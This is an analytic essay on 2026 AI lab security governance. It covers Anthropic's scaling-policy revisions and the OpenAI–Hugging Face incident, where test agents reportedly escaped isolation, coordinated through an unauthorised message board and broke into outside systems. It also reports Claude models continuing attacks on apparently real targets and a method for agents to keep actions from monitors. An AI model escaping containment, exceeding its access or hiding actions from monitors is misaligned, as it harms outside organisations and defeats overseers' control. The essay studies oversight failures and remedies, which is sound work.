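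Numerical risk estimates let people add up risks, compare them with costs and check the estimates later. If an analyst gives twenty small incidents a 10% chance each and twelve of them happen, the company knows not to trust her next estimate. The usual objection is that nobody knows the chance of a state stealing a leading model's weights, so "4%" makes a guess look like a measurement. Also, if a company closes one route, some attackers will try another, so risk will fall by less than estimated.

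Both objections are fair, but they also apply to colours, because a yellow rating is a guess too. With numbers, the company can at least work out how accurate the guess has to be. In the example, the control pays for itself if it cuts the yearly chance of theft by more than 0.66 percentage points. Experts who can't agree whether the cut is 1 point or 3 don't need to settle the matter, because the control is worth having either way. Matrices are quick and get people talking, so they are reasonable for sorting hundreds of minor problems, but they are a bad way to make decisions about protecting the model weights.

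Anthropic states many of its risk judgements in words rather than numbers. Its *Risk Report* (August 2026) goes from a threat model through a series of claims to an overall assessment, and includes a review by Claude. The claims use phrases such as "somewhat unlikely" and "very unlikely". Using words may be more honest when the danger is a model with hidden aims, since there is so little experience on which to base a number. But one reader may take "very unlikely" to mean one in fifty and another one in ten thousand, and that difference matters a lot when the risk is a catastrophe.

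### Anthropic's "forcing function"

Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. If a model reached a certain level of capability, the company had to have matching safeguards in place before going further. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described this as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate protection.

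Anthropic intended the policy partly for its own staff. It calls the policy a "forcing function", meaning something that makes people do work they would otherwise put off. Much of this work requires several departments to cooperate, and Anthropic acknowledges in the policy that the work may conflict with immediate commercial priorities. Security staff usually have to persuade a product team to make time for security work, but when a launch depends on a safeguard, the product team also wants it finished. The developers in Türpe's study never had a requirement that tied a launch to security work.

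Public promises can also help with hiring. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive says he asked new recruits who had joined because of a responsible practice to give that reason to the companies they had turned down. He says those companies then became much more interested in the practice. This is his own account, but it is plausible because AI companies compete hard for a few researchers.

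Such promises also give anyone who wants to launch a reason to argue that the model hasn't reached the threshold, or that the safeguard doesn't need to cover so much. A fair test of the policy is therefore whether Anthropic did the required work when it became inconvenient or changed the requirement instead.

The best evidence for the policy is Anthropic's introduction of its ASL-3 safeguards. Anthropic (2026) says the policy led it to develop better filters for dangerous requests, and that it put the safeguards in place at reasonable cost. Nobody can know what Anthropic would have done without the policy, but it did introduce the new security controls at the same time as the model they were for.

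In an earlier and much smaller case, by contrast, Anthropic loosened a requirement. In 2024 it admitted that it had finished a round of model tests three days after the three-month deadline. It extended the interval to six months because the short deadline had encouraged rushed tests. The reason was sensible and the lapse was harmless, but the change was also an early sign that Anthropic would adjust a requirement that didn't suit its work.

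### Leaving out insiders

Anthropic's ASL-3 security standard originally excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning employees under the influence of a very capable government. On 14 May 2025, days before activating ASL-3, the company amended a footnote to exclude all state-compromised insiders and all sophisticated insiders.

Anthropic argued that these people made little difference to the dangers ASL-3 was meant to address. It said the danger from weapons came from large numbers of people using a model without its safeguards, which was more likely to result from a jailbreak, a trick that gets a model to ignore its safeguards, than from theft. Only a few employees might be able to steal the weights. For AI that could do AI research, the company worried more about sabotage by the model.

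The company made the standard easier to meet shortly before announcing that it met it, which suggests it may have changed the standard so that it could pass. RAND's experts also generally considered insiders a serious threat. The argument has a weak point too, because a single employee who posted the weights online would give everyone a model without safeguards at once.

Anthropic is probably right that jailbreaks were the more likely route. But it hasn't said whether it could have met the older standard, and if it couldn't, the policy failed to force the work it was meant to. The company published the change and its reasons, so outsiders could at least argue about it.

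### From requirements to goals

Version 3 of the policy, in February 2026, made a much larger change by dropping the language that implied Anthropic would stop if it couldn't make a model safe enough. Anthropic also divided its old requirements into things it would do regardless of what its rivals did and things it thought the whole industry should do. It put RAND's SL4 security level, which should stop most state attacks, on the industry list. Instead of setting fixed requirements for future models, the company now publishes dated goals in a Frontier Safety Roadmap and reports whether it has met them.

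Anthropic gave several reasons. Capability thresholds had proved vague, since its models passed quick tests of biological knowledge but longer studies gave unclear results, and newer models came out before they ended. Governments had acted slowly. Some of the strongest safeguards might be impossible for one company alone, and RAND itself had judged SL5 out of reach. If Anthropic paused while less careful companies continued, those companies would set the pace.

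The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, considered the new policy a plan without real commitments. Anthropic now promises to make a good argument that its models are safe, he wrote, and "They decide what is a good argument." He saw nothing in the policy that would stop a release. He thought the old levels had been useful because they constrained the company, or at least forced it to admit when it broke a commitment.

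Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, were also unhappy at first but came to see the change more favourably. They noted that the old policy had always let Anthropic weaken its safeguards if competitors didn't match them, and they had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause. The old rules also gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that a model had reached a threshold, because doing so could trigger expensive safeguards or a halt. They thought honest goals were better than promises the company wouldn't keep. However, they worried that Anthropic would be judging its own progress, and suggested that it could at least commit to minimum staffing or spending on its goals.

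The change weakens the best argument Anthropic's security team can make to engineers. Before, the team could say that a future model couldn't launch without a certain control. Now it can say that the company will have to announce a missed goal if the control is missing. That still helps, because managers care about results that other people can count, but the control is easier to put off.

### The May 2026 delay

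One of the new system's first goals was to start "moonshot" security projects. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that the company had chosen two by 2 April, within three months. One was a small prototype of research under extreme security, including isolated networks. The other was a way to prove that a model's output came from a particular set of weights, so that an attacker couldn't secretly replace or alter the model.

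The first stage of the prototype project, a list of required components and an early cost analysis, was due on 15 May. On 5 May Anthropic moved the deadline to 30 September so that the people involved could work on broadly hardening its existing systems, which it expected to do more for safety. It also already doubted that isolated networks would be practical soon enough.

Ten days before a deadline, the company gave itself another four and a half months. Anyone who shares thezvi's view could say this is what one should expect from goals that bind nobody. Extreme security work also nearly always looks less urgent than the day's problems, which is why it needed something to force it forward.

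Anthropic's reading is more convincing in this case. An expensive isolated network does little good if attackers can get in through an old account with permanent access, and the company was moving engineers into security that spring. It also finished most of the delayed work. By October it had both the list and the prototype, and had begun using some of the listed controls. It hadn't focused on the physical security that the plan also called for. The project on model outputs also produced a working prototype, and a related check caught one harmless fault.

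Anthropic had to explain the delay because it had published a roadmap with a date. Without that date, outsiders would probably never have known that the work was late.

### Reaching a threshold

In November 2026 Anthropic decided that it had met its threshold for automated research, which concerns AI dramatically speeding up AI progress. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the company told investors it based this decision on what it expected from future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". Days earlier METR, an organisation that assesses AI risks, had agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the summer's models posed little catastrophic risk, but found it plausible that they had already crossed an early-warning threshold.

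This fits Williams and Freund's point about incentives. Anthropic no longer has to stop when it declares that the threshold has been reached, so it has less reason to avoid declaring it. Anthropic was also about to sell shares to the public, and a company that hides important information from investors can end up in court.

The declaration also shows how much the policy has loosened. Anthropic advises the industry that security at this threshold should be roughly SL4. Outsiders put the leading companies at about SL3, and Anthropic's target date for hardening its systems is still July 2027.

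On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve alignment and the security of the weights. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company was also moving more than 100 technical staff from work on more capable models to projects such as alignment. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay, according to the Associated Press report *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026).

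Anthropic held back a model for security reasons nine months after dropping the language that implied it would. Supporters can take this as proof that the company didn't need a binding rule, but sceptics can answer that Anthropic chose the length of the delay and will judge for itself when security is good enough. One commenter on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) asked whether the company might have reached a natural gap between training runs, which outsiders can't easily check. Investors didn't seem to mind the delay, since the shares rose on the news, according to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026).

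### Who owns risk at OpenAI?

OpenAI's equivalent policy, the Preparedness Framework, sets capability levels at which a model needs stronger safeguards. The company had a preparedness team to assess whether its models posed catastrophic risks and to design ways to contain them. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July, weeks after its models attacked Hugging Face.

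OpenAI denied this. A spokesperson told The Next Web (*OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*, 2026) that the team still existed and that the leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. Neither side disputes that senior people in existing teams now look after separate risks, but they disagree about whether what remains counts as a team.

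There is a good argument for dividing the work. Warnings sent to a central team can pile up unread, while specialists who sit with the engineers understand the system and can object before anyone builds the dangerous part. Tuladhar's security champion had this advantage.

If specialists each judge one kind of risk, nobody may see how the risks combine. A model whose hacking and self-improvement abilities are each slightly worrying might be very worrying overall. Specialists who work beside a product team may also come to feel pressure from its deadlines. Microsoft dealt with this in the 2000s by having people outside the product team do the final review.

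Much therefore depends on Jain's authority. If she can stop a launch and decides her specialists' pay and promotion, they can risk being unpopular with the teams around them. OpenAI has not said whether she has these powers. The Next Web pointed out that the company hadn't said who decided to slow its next model in August.

OpenAI was still applying the thresholds on 1 September, when its *Path to Astra* declared that the Astra model had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity, the first OpenAI model to do so, and needed stronger safeguards. This is reassuring, though a model's hacking ability is hard to overlook after an incident like the one at Hugging Face. A slower or less obvious danger would better test the new arrangement.

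OpenAI's safety rules and leadership were changing at the same time. The company was rewriting its Preparedness Framework in August, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) reported that the heads of ethics and of safety systems had left. Dylan Scandinaro, who had run preparedness for about five months, moved to work on self-improving AI. A manager who accepts a risk for a year may well be gone before the review. A company with this much turnover therefore needs each new owner to read what the last one accepted and either sign it again or fix the problem.

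## What did the 2026 OpenAI–Hugging Face incident change?

In July 2026, OpenAI models taking a cybersecurity test escaped their isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face and, to a lesser extent, other organisations. OpenAI staff had seen signs of trouble about six weeks before the break-in, so the incident is also a well-documented example of a company failing to act on a warning. Nearly all the evidence about who knew what comes from OpenAI, which published a blog post, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), and a longer technical report on 26 August.

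### From the first warning to the discovery

The models were working as agents, which OpenAI meant to keep apart from one another and off the internet.

| Date in 2026 | What staff learned | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | One team saw an agent using an unauthorised message board and reaching the internet | OpenAI has not said |
| 27 June | Responders traced an alert to a cybersecurity test whose agents were using a message board and probing the network | On-call staff advised that the test could keep running |
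| 5 July | After an outage, responders found that someone had taken control of a shared research service | They took it offline, closed the known gaps and rebuilt it |
| 7 July | Nothing new | Cybersecurity tests resumed |
| 16–17 July | Hugging Face announced a break-in | OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
| 19 July | An alert showed unusual account activity inside OpenAI | Responders investigated and began stopping the tests |
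| 20 July | Responders found Hugging Face login details among files the agents had stored | They contacted Hugging Face, and the two companies matched their evidence |

OpenAI disclosed its involvement on 21 July. Four days earlier it had still thought it might be one of the victims.

Staff made different mistakes on 27 June and 5 July. In June the responders had the important facts and decided the test could continue. In July, according to OpenAI, the leaders handling the incident did not know about the message board or why it mattered, although responders had known about it for eight days. Better communication would have helped in July, but in June staff needed a stricter rule about when to stop a test.

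### Why the warning did not travel

In its plan for preventing another incident, OpenAI wrote that misbehaviour by agents does not always fit the usual categories of safety or security incident, and that recognising it can require people from several specialist teams.

The events of early July fit this explanation. The security team treated the outage as a break-in, so it found and closed the weaknesses and restored the service. That is a sensible response to a human intruder, but each new test started more agents with the same tendencies, and they were back on the internet a day after testing resumed. Someone who studied model behaviour might have asked why the agents kept trying to get out, and whether to hold off testing until the team knew. Siva Kumar and colleagues had found a similar gap in 2020 between the people who built models and the people who secured them.

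Nobody was watching the agents' reasoning either. OpenAI had automated monitors that read what a model writes as it works through a problem, but it ran them mainly on training runs and on the coding agents its staff used. It had also left out some of the safeguards it uses with customers, to measure the most the models could do on dangerous tasks.

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) published an independent review, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, on the same day as OpenAI's report. They estimated that about 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. Two of the reviewers work for METR and the third for Redwood Research, another AI safety group. They spent a total of six days at OpenAI, took no payment and received more than a thousand unredacted transcripts. OpenAI could remove private information from their post,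 but the reviewers were satisfied that they had disclosed any removal important to their conclusions.

However, they studied the agents rather than the staff. Their agreement with OpenAI excluded the events in training, the company's own investigation and its planned fixes from the study. They could show how much activity OpenAI had missed, but they could not check OpenAI's explanation of why the warning led to no action.

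OpenAI was also inconsistent about how much blame to accept. In its blog post, it admitted a mistake, writing that some early signals "should have triggered an earlier response", but in the technical report it wrote only that they "could have". *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026), from the security research firm IANS, took the harsher view, pointing to significant gaps in monitoring and governance.

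### What changed for researchers

On 20 July OpenAI blocked the cybersecurity test from running. The wider pause on research covered runs of its leading models that could execute code or use internet-connected tools, so even a researcher with a harmless coding test had to stop. OpenAI restored a more limited way to run code fairly quickly, but other work needed individual review first.

The researcher might have had to rebuild her test even with permission to resume. Agents used to install outside packages through a shared service, which OpenAI removed from that environment. Code written by a model now had to run in a virtual machine, a simulated computer isolated from the real one. OpenAI also planned two independent layers of network restrictions, so that a single mistake would not let a model out.

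Responders also had to find every copy of the models involved. By 23 July they reported that they had stopped all work with the model family mainly responsible and locked away the weights. Six days later they found another checkpoint from that family still in use. This happened during an emergency that executives were following closely, so keeping track of old checkpoints is probably even harder in an ordinary month.

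OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks, and training strengthens the behavior that earned a good score. The pause was narrower than Microsoft's halt to Windows development in 2002, but OpenAI similarly moved staff to security and safety work. It kept its largest planned run on hold after the two weeks ended.

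The company first moved safety research into the new secure environments, along with alignment research, which tries to make AI systems behave as their developers intend. This gave safety researchers an advantage over colleagues working on model capabilities, who might have to wait to restart their experiments. It may also have encouraged people to describe their projects as safety research, so someone presumably had to judge the borderline cases.

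The incident was not the only reason for these changes. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported on 7 August that OpenAI could not rule out "critical" hacking abilities in Astra, and had paused internal work with the model where that work didn't meet stricter security requirements. According to Fortune (2026), the company's policy already committed it to pausing development at that threshold, and it told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". Some of these safeguards would therefore probably have come anyway. But OpenAI had never paused development over safety concerns until then, and the incident made it much harder to argue that the danger was hypothetical.

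### Thirty minutes to rule out a real problem

OpenAI also changed what staff are supposed to do when they receive an alert. In its new monitoring system, small detectors check a model's internal activity as it produces each token and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators, which examine the model's reasoning and actions. OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of the system detecting something worrying.

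If the model seems to have crossed a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams at any hour. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can establish conclusively within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. If both steps took as long as the company allows, a model could keep running for about an hour after the system first detected a problem.

The new rule reverses the burden of proof. On 27 June the on-call staff looked for a reason to stop the test and decided they didn't have one. Under the new rule, they would have needed to show that nothing was wrong to continue the test. They could not have called the alarm false, because they had already confirmed that the agents were using a message board and probing the network. If the system rated the alert as severe, they should have paused the test.

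eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that the work stops immediately when the 30 minutes are up. OpenAI's own wording was weaker, since it only "expected" teams to pause. In August someone still had to make the decision, although the company was building a way to end a test automatically if nobody answered the page.

The rule will also be hard to follow if most alarms are false. Suppose the system watches a million runs a week, ten of which involve a serious violation. It catches nine of the ten and wrongly flags one in every 10,000 harmless runs, which adds about 100 false alarms. Only 9 of the 109 alerts, or about 8%, would be real. After a dozen false alarms in a row, a tired engineer may easily feel certain within half an hour, much as users of Claude Code got used to approving its commands. OpenAI did not give its false-alarm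 rate in August.

The company also promised clearer rules about which teams must respond, who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. The rule on restarts would have been useful on 7 July. Whoever restarts a test should have to hear from people who understand the models as well as those who fixed the servers. To arrange this, OpenAI is centralising its incident response, even though it has spread responsibility for catastrophic risks among several leaders. The two arrangements can work together if the specialists know where to send a warning.

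### What monitoring costs

Monitoring uses computing power that could otherwise go to research. OpenAI estimated that it takes roughly 20% as much computing as the inference it monitors (running models, as opposed to updating their weights), with large differences between kinds of work.

eWeek described this as giving up a fifth of an advanced cluster, which is too high. Suppose a cluster does 1,000 hours of computing, of which 400 go to running monitored models and the other 600 to updating weights and other work. Monitoring would add 80 hours, or 8% of the original total. In September Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, said the company had moved 5–10% of its computing away from training, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), Newsroom America's summary of an MIT Technology Review interview. This is about the same size as the invented example, although Chen's figure may cover more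 than monitoring.

The overhead depends on how much work the company chooses to monitor. Before the July incident, which happened during a test, OpenAI concentrated its monitoring on the work it considered most dangerous. In August it required monitoring for all reinforcement learning and tests that involved tools and a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the incident. For Astra, it extended the requirement to all tool use. A research team can't avoid the overhead by calling its work a quick test.

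OpenAI calculated that its new system would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. This estimate may be too favourable, because by then OpenAI had studied the incident and improved its monitors to catch the same kinds of behaviour. An earlier alert alone would not have been enough, since staff received an alert on 27 June and let the test continue. The monitoring is therefore much more useful with the 30-minute rule.

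### What happened after August

The new controls did not prevent another escape. In September, a research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI contained the incident but again paused training of its most capable models. Training resumed on 1 October without internet access, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), a Reuters report. It is unclear whether this included the very large run on hold since the summer.

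Before restarting training, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of the new environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws, which the company fixed. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* reports results including new routes to the internet and ways for agents on separate tasks to communicate. These were the same general problems as in July, but this time OpenAI was looking for them, with training stopped.

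In October, two outside reviewers, METR and Redwood Research, disclosed another weakness. In a pilot review earlier in the year, they had found a way for agents to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. The 30-minute rule can't help with unmonitored actions. OpenAI told the reviewers it had fixed every flaw that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

OpenAI also searched its records of agent activity back to January 2026, and by late October it had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. Some of them found out late; the Australian government, for example, said OpenAI took 84 days to notify it of a breach of the national health-care system. In August, the company had promised to clarify responsibilities, including that of deciding when to warn outsiders.

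By November OpenAI had released Astra models to the public, and its published rules had become stricter. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reported that the company was monitoring all internal uses that involved tools, whereas in August it had required this only for certain models and kinds of work. OpenAI had also introduced Control Room, a tool for tracking and stopping AI workloads. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), training now stops automatically if a model reaches the internet, and staff can halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of giving the order.

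OpenAI therefore kept and extended its monitoring rule after Astra's release. None of these announcements shows how often staff received severe alerts or how they responded. The 35-second figure measures how fast the machines respond after someone decides to stop, but the difficulty in June was getting someone to make that decision.

### How Anthropic, Google and Meta responded

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to review its own tests. Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* reported that Anthropic found three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems. Anthropic had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. One older model continued its attack after recognising that the target was probably real, while a newer research model stopped.

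Anthropic at first stressed the configuration error and said it had no evidence that the models were pursuing goals of their own. By September it had disclosed a fourth incident, and in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) it judged that the models had also misbehaved, because they discounted evidence that the systems were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. Engineers can correct a wrong setting in an afternoon, but a reckless model may need more training and will be dangerous again the next time someone makes a mistake.

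Meta also blamed a configuration error, but one made by an outside company testing its model, according to Office of Rep. Lieu's *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026). The model, still in development, had broken into another organisation's system. Even if the tester was at fault, Meta had chosen the tester and supplied the model, so it still needed to check the test environment. Google later confirmed an incident. The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini model had hacked three companies during tests.

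Much less is public about what Meta and Google changed afterwards, so their responses are hard to compare with OpenAI's. Incident counts are also a poor comparison, because a company that searches its old records, as Anthropic did to its credit, will find more incidents.

The Decoder reported that METR asked AI companies to log such incidents systematically and investigate the most serious ones in depth, ideally with independent researchers. METR had already documented dozens of further incidents across the major companies. A shared log could help with the problem OpenAI had in July, since the next person to see a strange message board could check whether anyone had seen one before.

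In November, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire would work inside the company to assess its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring. It planned to include a secure workspace, discussions with employees and a way to settle disputes. Assessors who can question employees might be able to find out why a warning was ignored, which the August reviewers had no mandate to do.

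### Lasting change or a reaction to a crisis?

The most encouraging sign of a lasting change is the September pause, when OpenAI stopped training its most capable models over an incident it had already contained. In June, its staff had known that agents were misusing internal systems and let the test continue. In September, the company accepted a large and immediate setback because of what might happen next, which it had not done before that summer.

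Many of the new controls will also be hard to drop quietly. Once OpenAI has rebuilt its training environments to work offline, a researcher can't reconnect a model just because a deadline is close. The company has also come to treat its own tests as dangerous. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, argued in July, "External deployment is just no longer the important barrier for harm" (quoted in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*). A company that accepts this has to protect its research clusters as carefully as its products.

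However, OpenAI made all these changes while governments, journalists and the organisations its agents had broken into were watching. A second serious escape would have been extremely embarrassing, so even leaders who cared only about the company's reputation might have paused training in September. Microsoft also made real improvements after public humiliation, but its attention to security later faded.

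Chen said that the known escapes belonged to one cluster of activity in May and June, involving the same few models and flawed testing procedures that OpenAI had since dropped. This explanation is somewhat concerning because researchers who believe it may come to see the new rules as a remedy for a problem that no longer exists. The September incident is evidence against that view, because it happened after the company had taken preventive measures.

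Some of the rules were also unfinished. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in late September, argued that developers "should" have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any major reinforcement learning run, but the company was still working on a framework to put this into practice. Such a requirement would be more likely to outlast the crisis than an instruction to be careful, especially if someone outside the research team had to approve the documents.

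The evidence indicates that OpenAI's systems changed, and so did what its leaders are willing to stop. Whether engineering culture changed is less clear, because researchers' own accounts of how they now work are missing. The hardest case is an on-call engineer who gets an ambiguous alert at night about an expensive run, shortly before a launch, when no executive is paying attention. OpenAI could show what happens in such cases by publishing how many severe alerts it receives, how many lead to a pause within 30 minutes, and whether pauses become rarer as a release approaches.

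## How much does security slow AI research?

When OpenAI paused work on its research clusters in 2026, the slowdown was obvious to everyone involved. More often, security slows research in ways that leave little record, such as a request that sits overnight or an experiment nobody proposes because it would be too much trouble. More than half of the software professionals in DORA's 2022 survey said their company's security processes slowed development, but no leading AI company has published a figure for its own researchers. The best evidence is a detailed argument by a safety researcher, a few statements by Anthropic, and forecasters' estimates of the effects of a recent delay.

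### Braun's argument

Dan Braun of Apollo Research, speaking for himself and not his employer, argued in 2025 that many people in AI badly underestimate how much strict security would slow them down. He meant security that could stop the most capable states, which RAND calls SL5, so his argument applies less to the controls companies have today.

Security slows research partly by making researchers wait. A researcher would need approval before running certain experiments or using certain tools, and if a false alarm locked her workspace, she would have to wait for someone to unlock it. She couldn't run some other experiments at all. Security staff might refuse to let a large file of results leave the network in case it revealed too much about the weights. Braun thought this could be especially hard on interpretability research, which studies what goes on inside a model.

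She would also get less help. Fewer colleagues would have clearance to discuss her ideas, and she would see fewer of the results other teams already had. She might not have the newest model as an assistant either, because nobody would trust it yet. Braun thought that lacking the newest model might seem a small loss in 2025 but would become a large one once models matched human researchers.

RAND's SL5 measures also include strict limits on who can supply outside software, but Braun guessed that a list of the software researchers use at a leading company would be longer than his article, and that hobbyists maintain much of that software. A company could write its own replacements, but only its staff would use them, so flaws would probably last longer than in a popular package, where many users report bugs. The company might also have to hire many more engineers, any of whom could plant a flaw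 on purpose.

Braun thought safety research might suffer more than work on making models more capable. Researchers have no general theory for predicting how a powerful model will behave, so they mostly experiment on the most powerful one they have. They train it in different ways, or look for holes in the systems that monitor it. They need wide access to the weights for this work, and those are the weights a security team most wants to restrict.

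Braun's fear is plausible, but a company can choose who gets access first, as OpenAI did when it gave safety research priority after the Hugging Face incident. The fear is more likely to come true at a company that gives out access according to commercial value.

He nevertheless called the slowdown "a minimal price to pay" when a company is developing something that might cause extreme harm. He didn't claim that security measures would provide complete protection. Strict limits on outgoing traffic make weights hard to steal, but experiments need a lot of outside data, so an attacker could still send in doctored examples.

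Braun's argument is an informed guess by someone who does this kind of research. He gave no figure for the slowdown and couldn't have observed it, because no AI company had reached SL5.

### Why rare long waits matter most

Suppose a researcher's experiments each take six hours from plan to result, and she needs each result before starting the next run. If one run in four waits two hours for approval, the average cycle grows by half an hour, or about 8%, which she might hardly notice. If those waits last 24 hours, perhaps because the approver is travelling, the average grows by six hours and her research takes twice as long.

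The average delay per run is the share of runs that wait multiplied by the average length of those waits. A few very long waits can therefore add as much delay as many moderate ones.

| Runs that wait | Length of wait | Average cycle | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 6 hours | None |
| 1 in 4 | 2 hours | 6.5 hours | 8% |
| 1 in 4 | 24 hours | 12 hours | 100% |
| 1 in 20 | 24 hours | 7.2 hours | 20% |
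| 1 in 100 | 5 days | 7.2 hours | 20% |

In every row, most runs still take six hours, so a security team that looked only at the typical run would conclude that its controls cause no delay. The same goes for approval times. If 95 requests out of 100 take ten minutes and the other five take three days, the typical wait is ten minutes, but those five requests account for 96% of the total waiting time. Having a second approver on call would help far more than making the quick approvals instant, which would save almost no time.

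Even if long waits are rare for any single run, they also add up over a project. A project of 12 runs in a row might take three days without approvals. If each run has a one-in-four chance of a day's wait, the project takes six days on average and has about a 3% chance of avoiding any wait.

The example exaggerates how much security slows a researcher who can do other work while she waits. If she has three unrelated experiments under way, a delay to one matters much less. Delays matter most when each step depends on the last, or when a whole team is waiting for the same result.

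As AI speeds up research, waiting for security approval takes up a larger share of the total time. If agents cut a researcher's work on each run from six hours to two, but approvals take as long as before, a 24-hour wait in one run out of four lengthens the average cycle from two hours to eight. Her research then takes four times as long as it would without approvals, compared with twice as long before. A control that seemed tolerable in 2024 may therefore be a serious obstacle by 2027, even if nobody has changed it.

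### What Anthropic has measured

In May 2025 Anthropic wrote that its stricter rules for changing sensitive code had improved its defences "without significantly reducing engineering velocity", but it gave no figures. It made no such claim about access approvals, egress limits or the block on unapproved programs, which researchers probably run into more often than the code rules.

The claim is believable for code review because Claude does some of the reviewing. Engineers often make a small correction after a change has passed review, and under strict rules someone has to look at it again. Claude helps with these repeat reviews and with other routine changes, especially to less sensitive files. An engineer who would have waited until morning for a colleague to recheck one line can presumably finish the same day. But Anthropic didn't say how many flaws Claude misses, and a malicious engineer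 would have good reason to disguise a harmful change as a small correction.

Isolated networks would disrupt research much more, because a researcher can't fetch a package or look something up online from inside one. In 2025 Anthropic described its egress limits as a step towards such networks, in case they became necessary. In May 2026 it expressed doubts about whether isolated networks were feasible within one to two years. It had little reason to invent these doubts, since they were an awkward admission about one of its own projects.

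By October, Anthropic was using prototype environments to test how much productivity would be lost, so that evidence could replace discussion. Staff also examined which systems would take longest to change.

The results are still unpublished, so outsiders don't know how much slower the work was or which kinds of research suffered most. The company also hasn't said whether the tests changed its mind about the one to two years. Its plan to isolate some finished models soon doesn't answer these questions, because a finished model does much the same job every day, while researchers constantly need new data and tools.

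Even good results from such a test might understate how much security slows research. Staff try out a prototype with workloads they already know how to run. The test would measure how much longer those workloads take, but it wouldn't count the experiments people stop proposing or the ideas they would have picked up from another team. To catch those effects, a company would have to move some research teams into the secure environment for several months and compare their discoveries with those of similar teams outside.

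There is also some indirect evidence that current security has not crippled research. Ortutay reported METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. During that year the company had hardened its systems and moved some researchers to security work. Nolan (2026) reported in September that it had also paused training of unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents with its models.

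METR's researchers attributed much of the faster progress to AI. The gains from AI could easily have hidden a large loss from security, and nobody knows how fast Anthropic would have moved without the new controls. But the estimate makes it hard to argue that today's level of security halts research. It also gives more weight to Braun's worry about losing the newest models, since researchers now depend on them so much.

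### The November 2026 delay

Anthropic's six-week postponement of its next pretraining run is the clearest public example of a company giving up research time partly for security. Pretraining is the first and usually the largest stage of training a model. Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the delay was for alignment as well as security, so the six weeks can't all be attributed to security, and Anthropic hasn't said how it would divide them.

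The run moved from November to January. In a passage that StanislavKrym quotes, Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He said Anthropic would wait longer if it wasn't satisfied by January.

Forecasters at the AI Futures Project, which models how fast AI might develop, estimated a much smaller effect. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) wrote that their model put the median effect on the arrival of dangerous capabilities at two to three days, which he thought was slightly too low.

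Amodei and Lifland could both be right, because they were measuring different things. Anthropic's next model may well reach customers six weeks late, which matters in a close race. But its other research continues during the delay. Staff can improve their methods and use the computers for something else, so the run that starts in January may be better than one started in November. If the estimate is about right, a six-week delay to a single run slows AI progress by less than a week.

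Anthropic also announced that, as an experiment, it will wait 14 days after training a model that "advances the frontier" before using it in research to make future models more capable. Lifland's group estimated that continuing this practice while AI takes over AI research would delay the full automation of that research by a median of about two weeks, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks.

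The shorter wait has the larger effect because it applies to every new model instead of just one. It imposes one of the burdens Braun lists, doing without the newest model, although it isn't a security control. This supports his view that going without the newest model would become burdensome. The wait applies only to capabilities research, so safety researchers can use a new model first, which is the opposite of what Braun feared.

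All these figures come from a forecasting model with many uncertain assumptions. Lifland's group also wants AI companies to pause this kind of research as soon as possible, so it would not be inclined to exaggerate what Anthropic gave up.

### Can better tools remove the cost?

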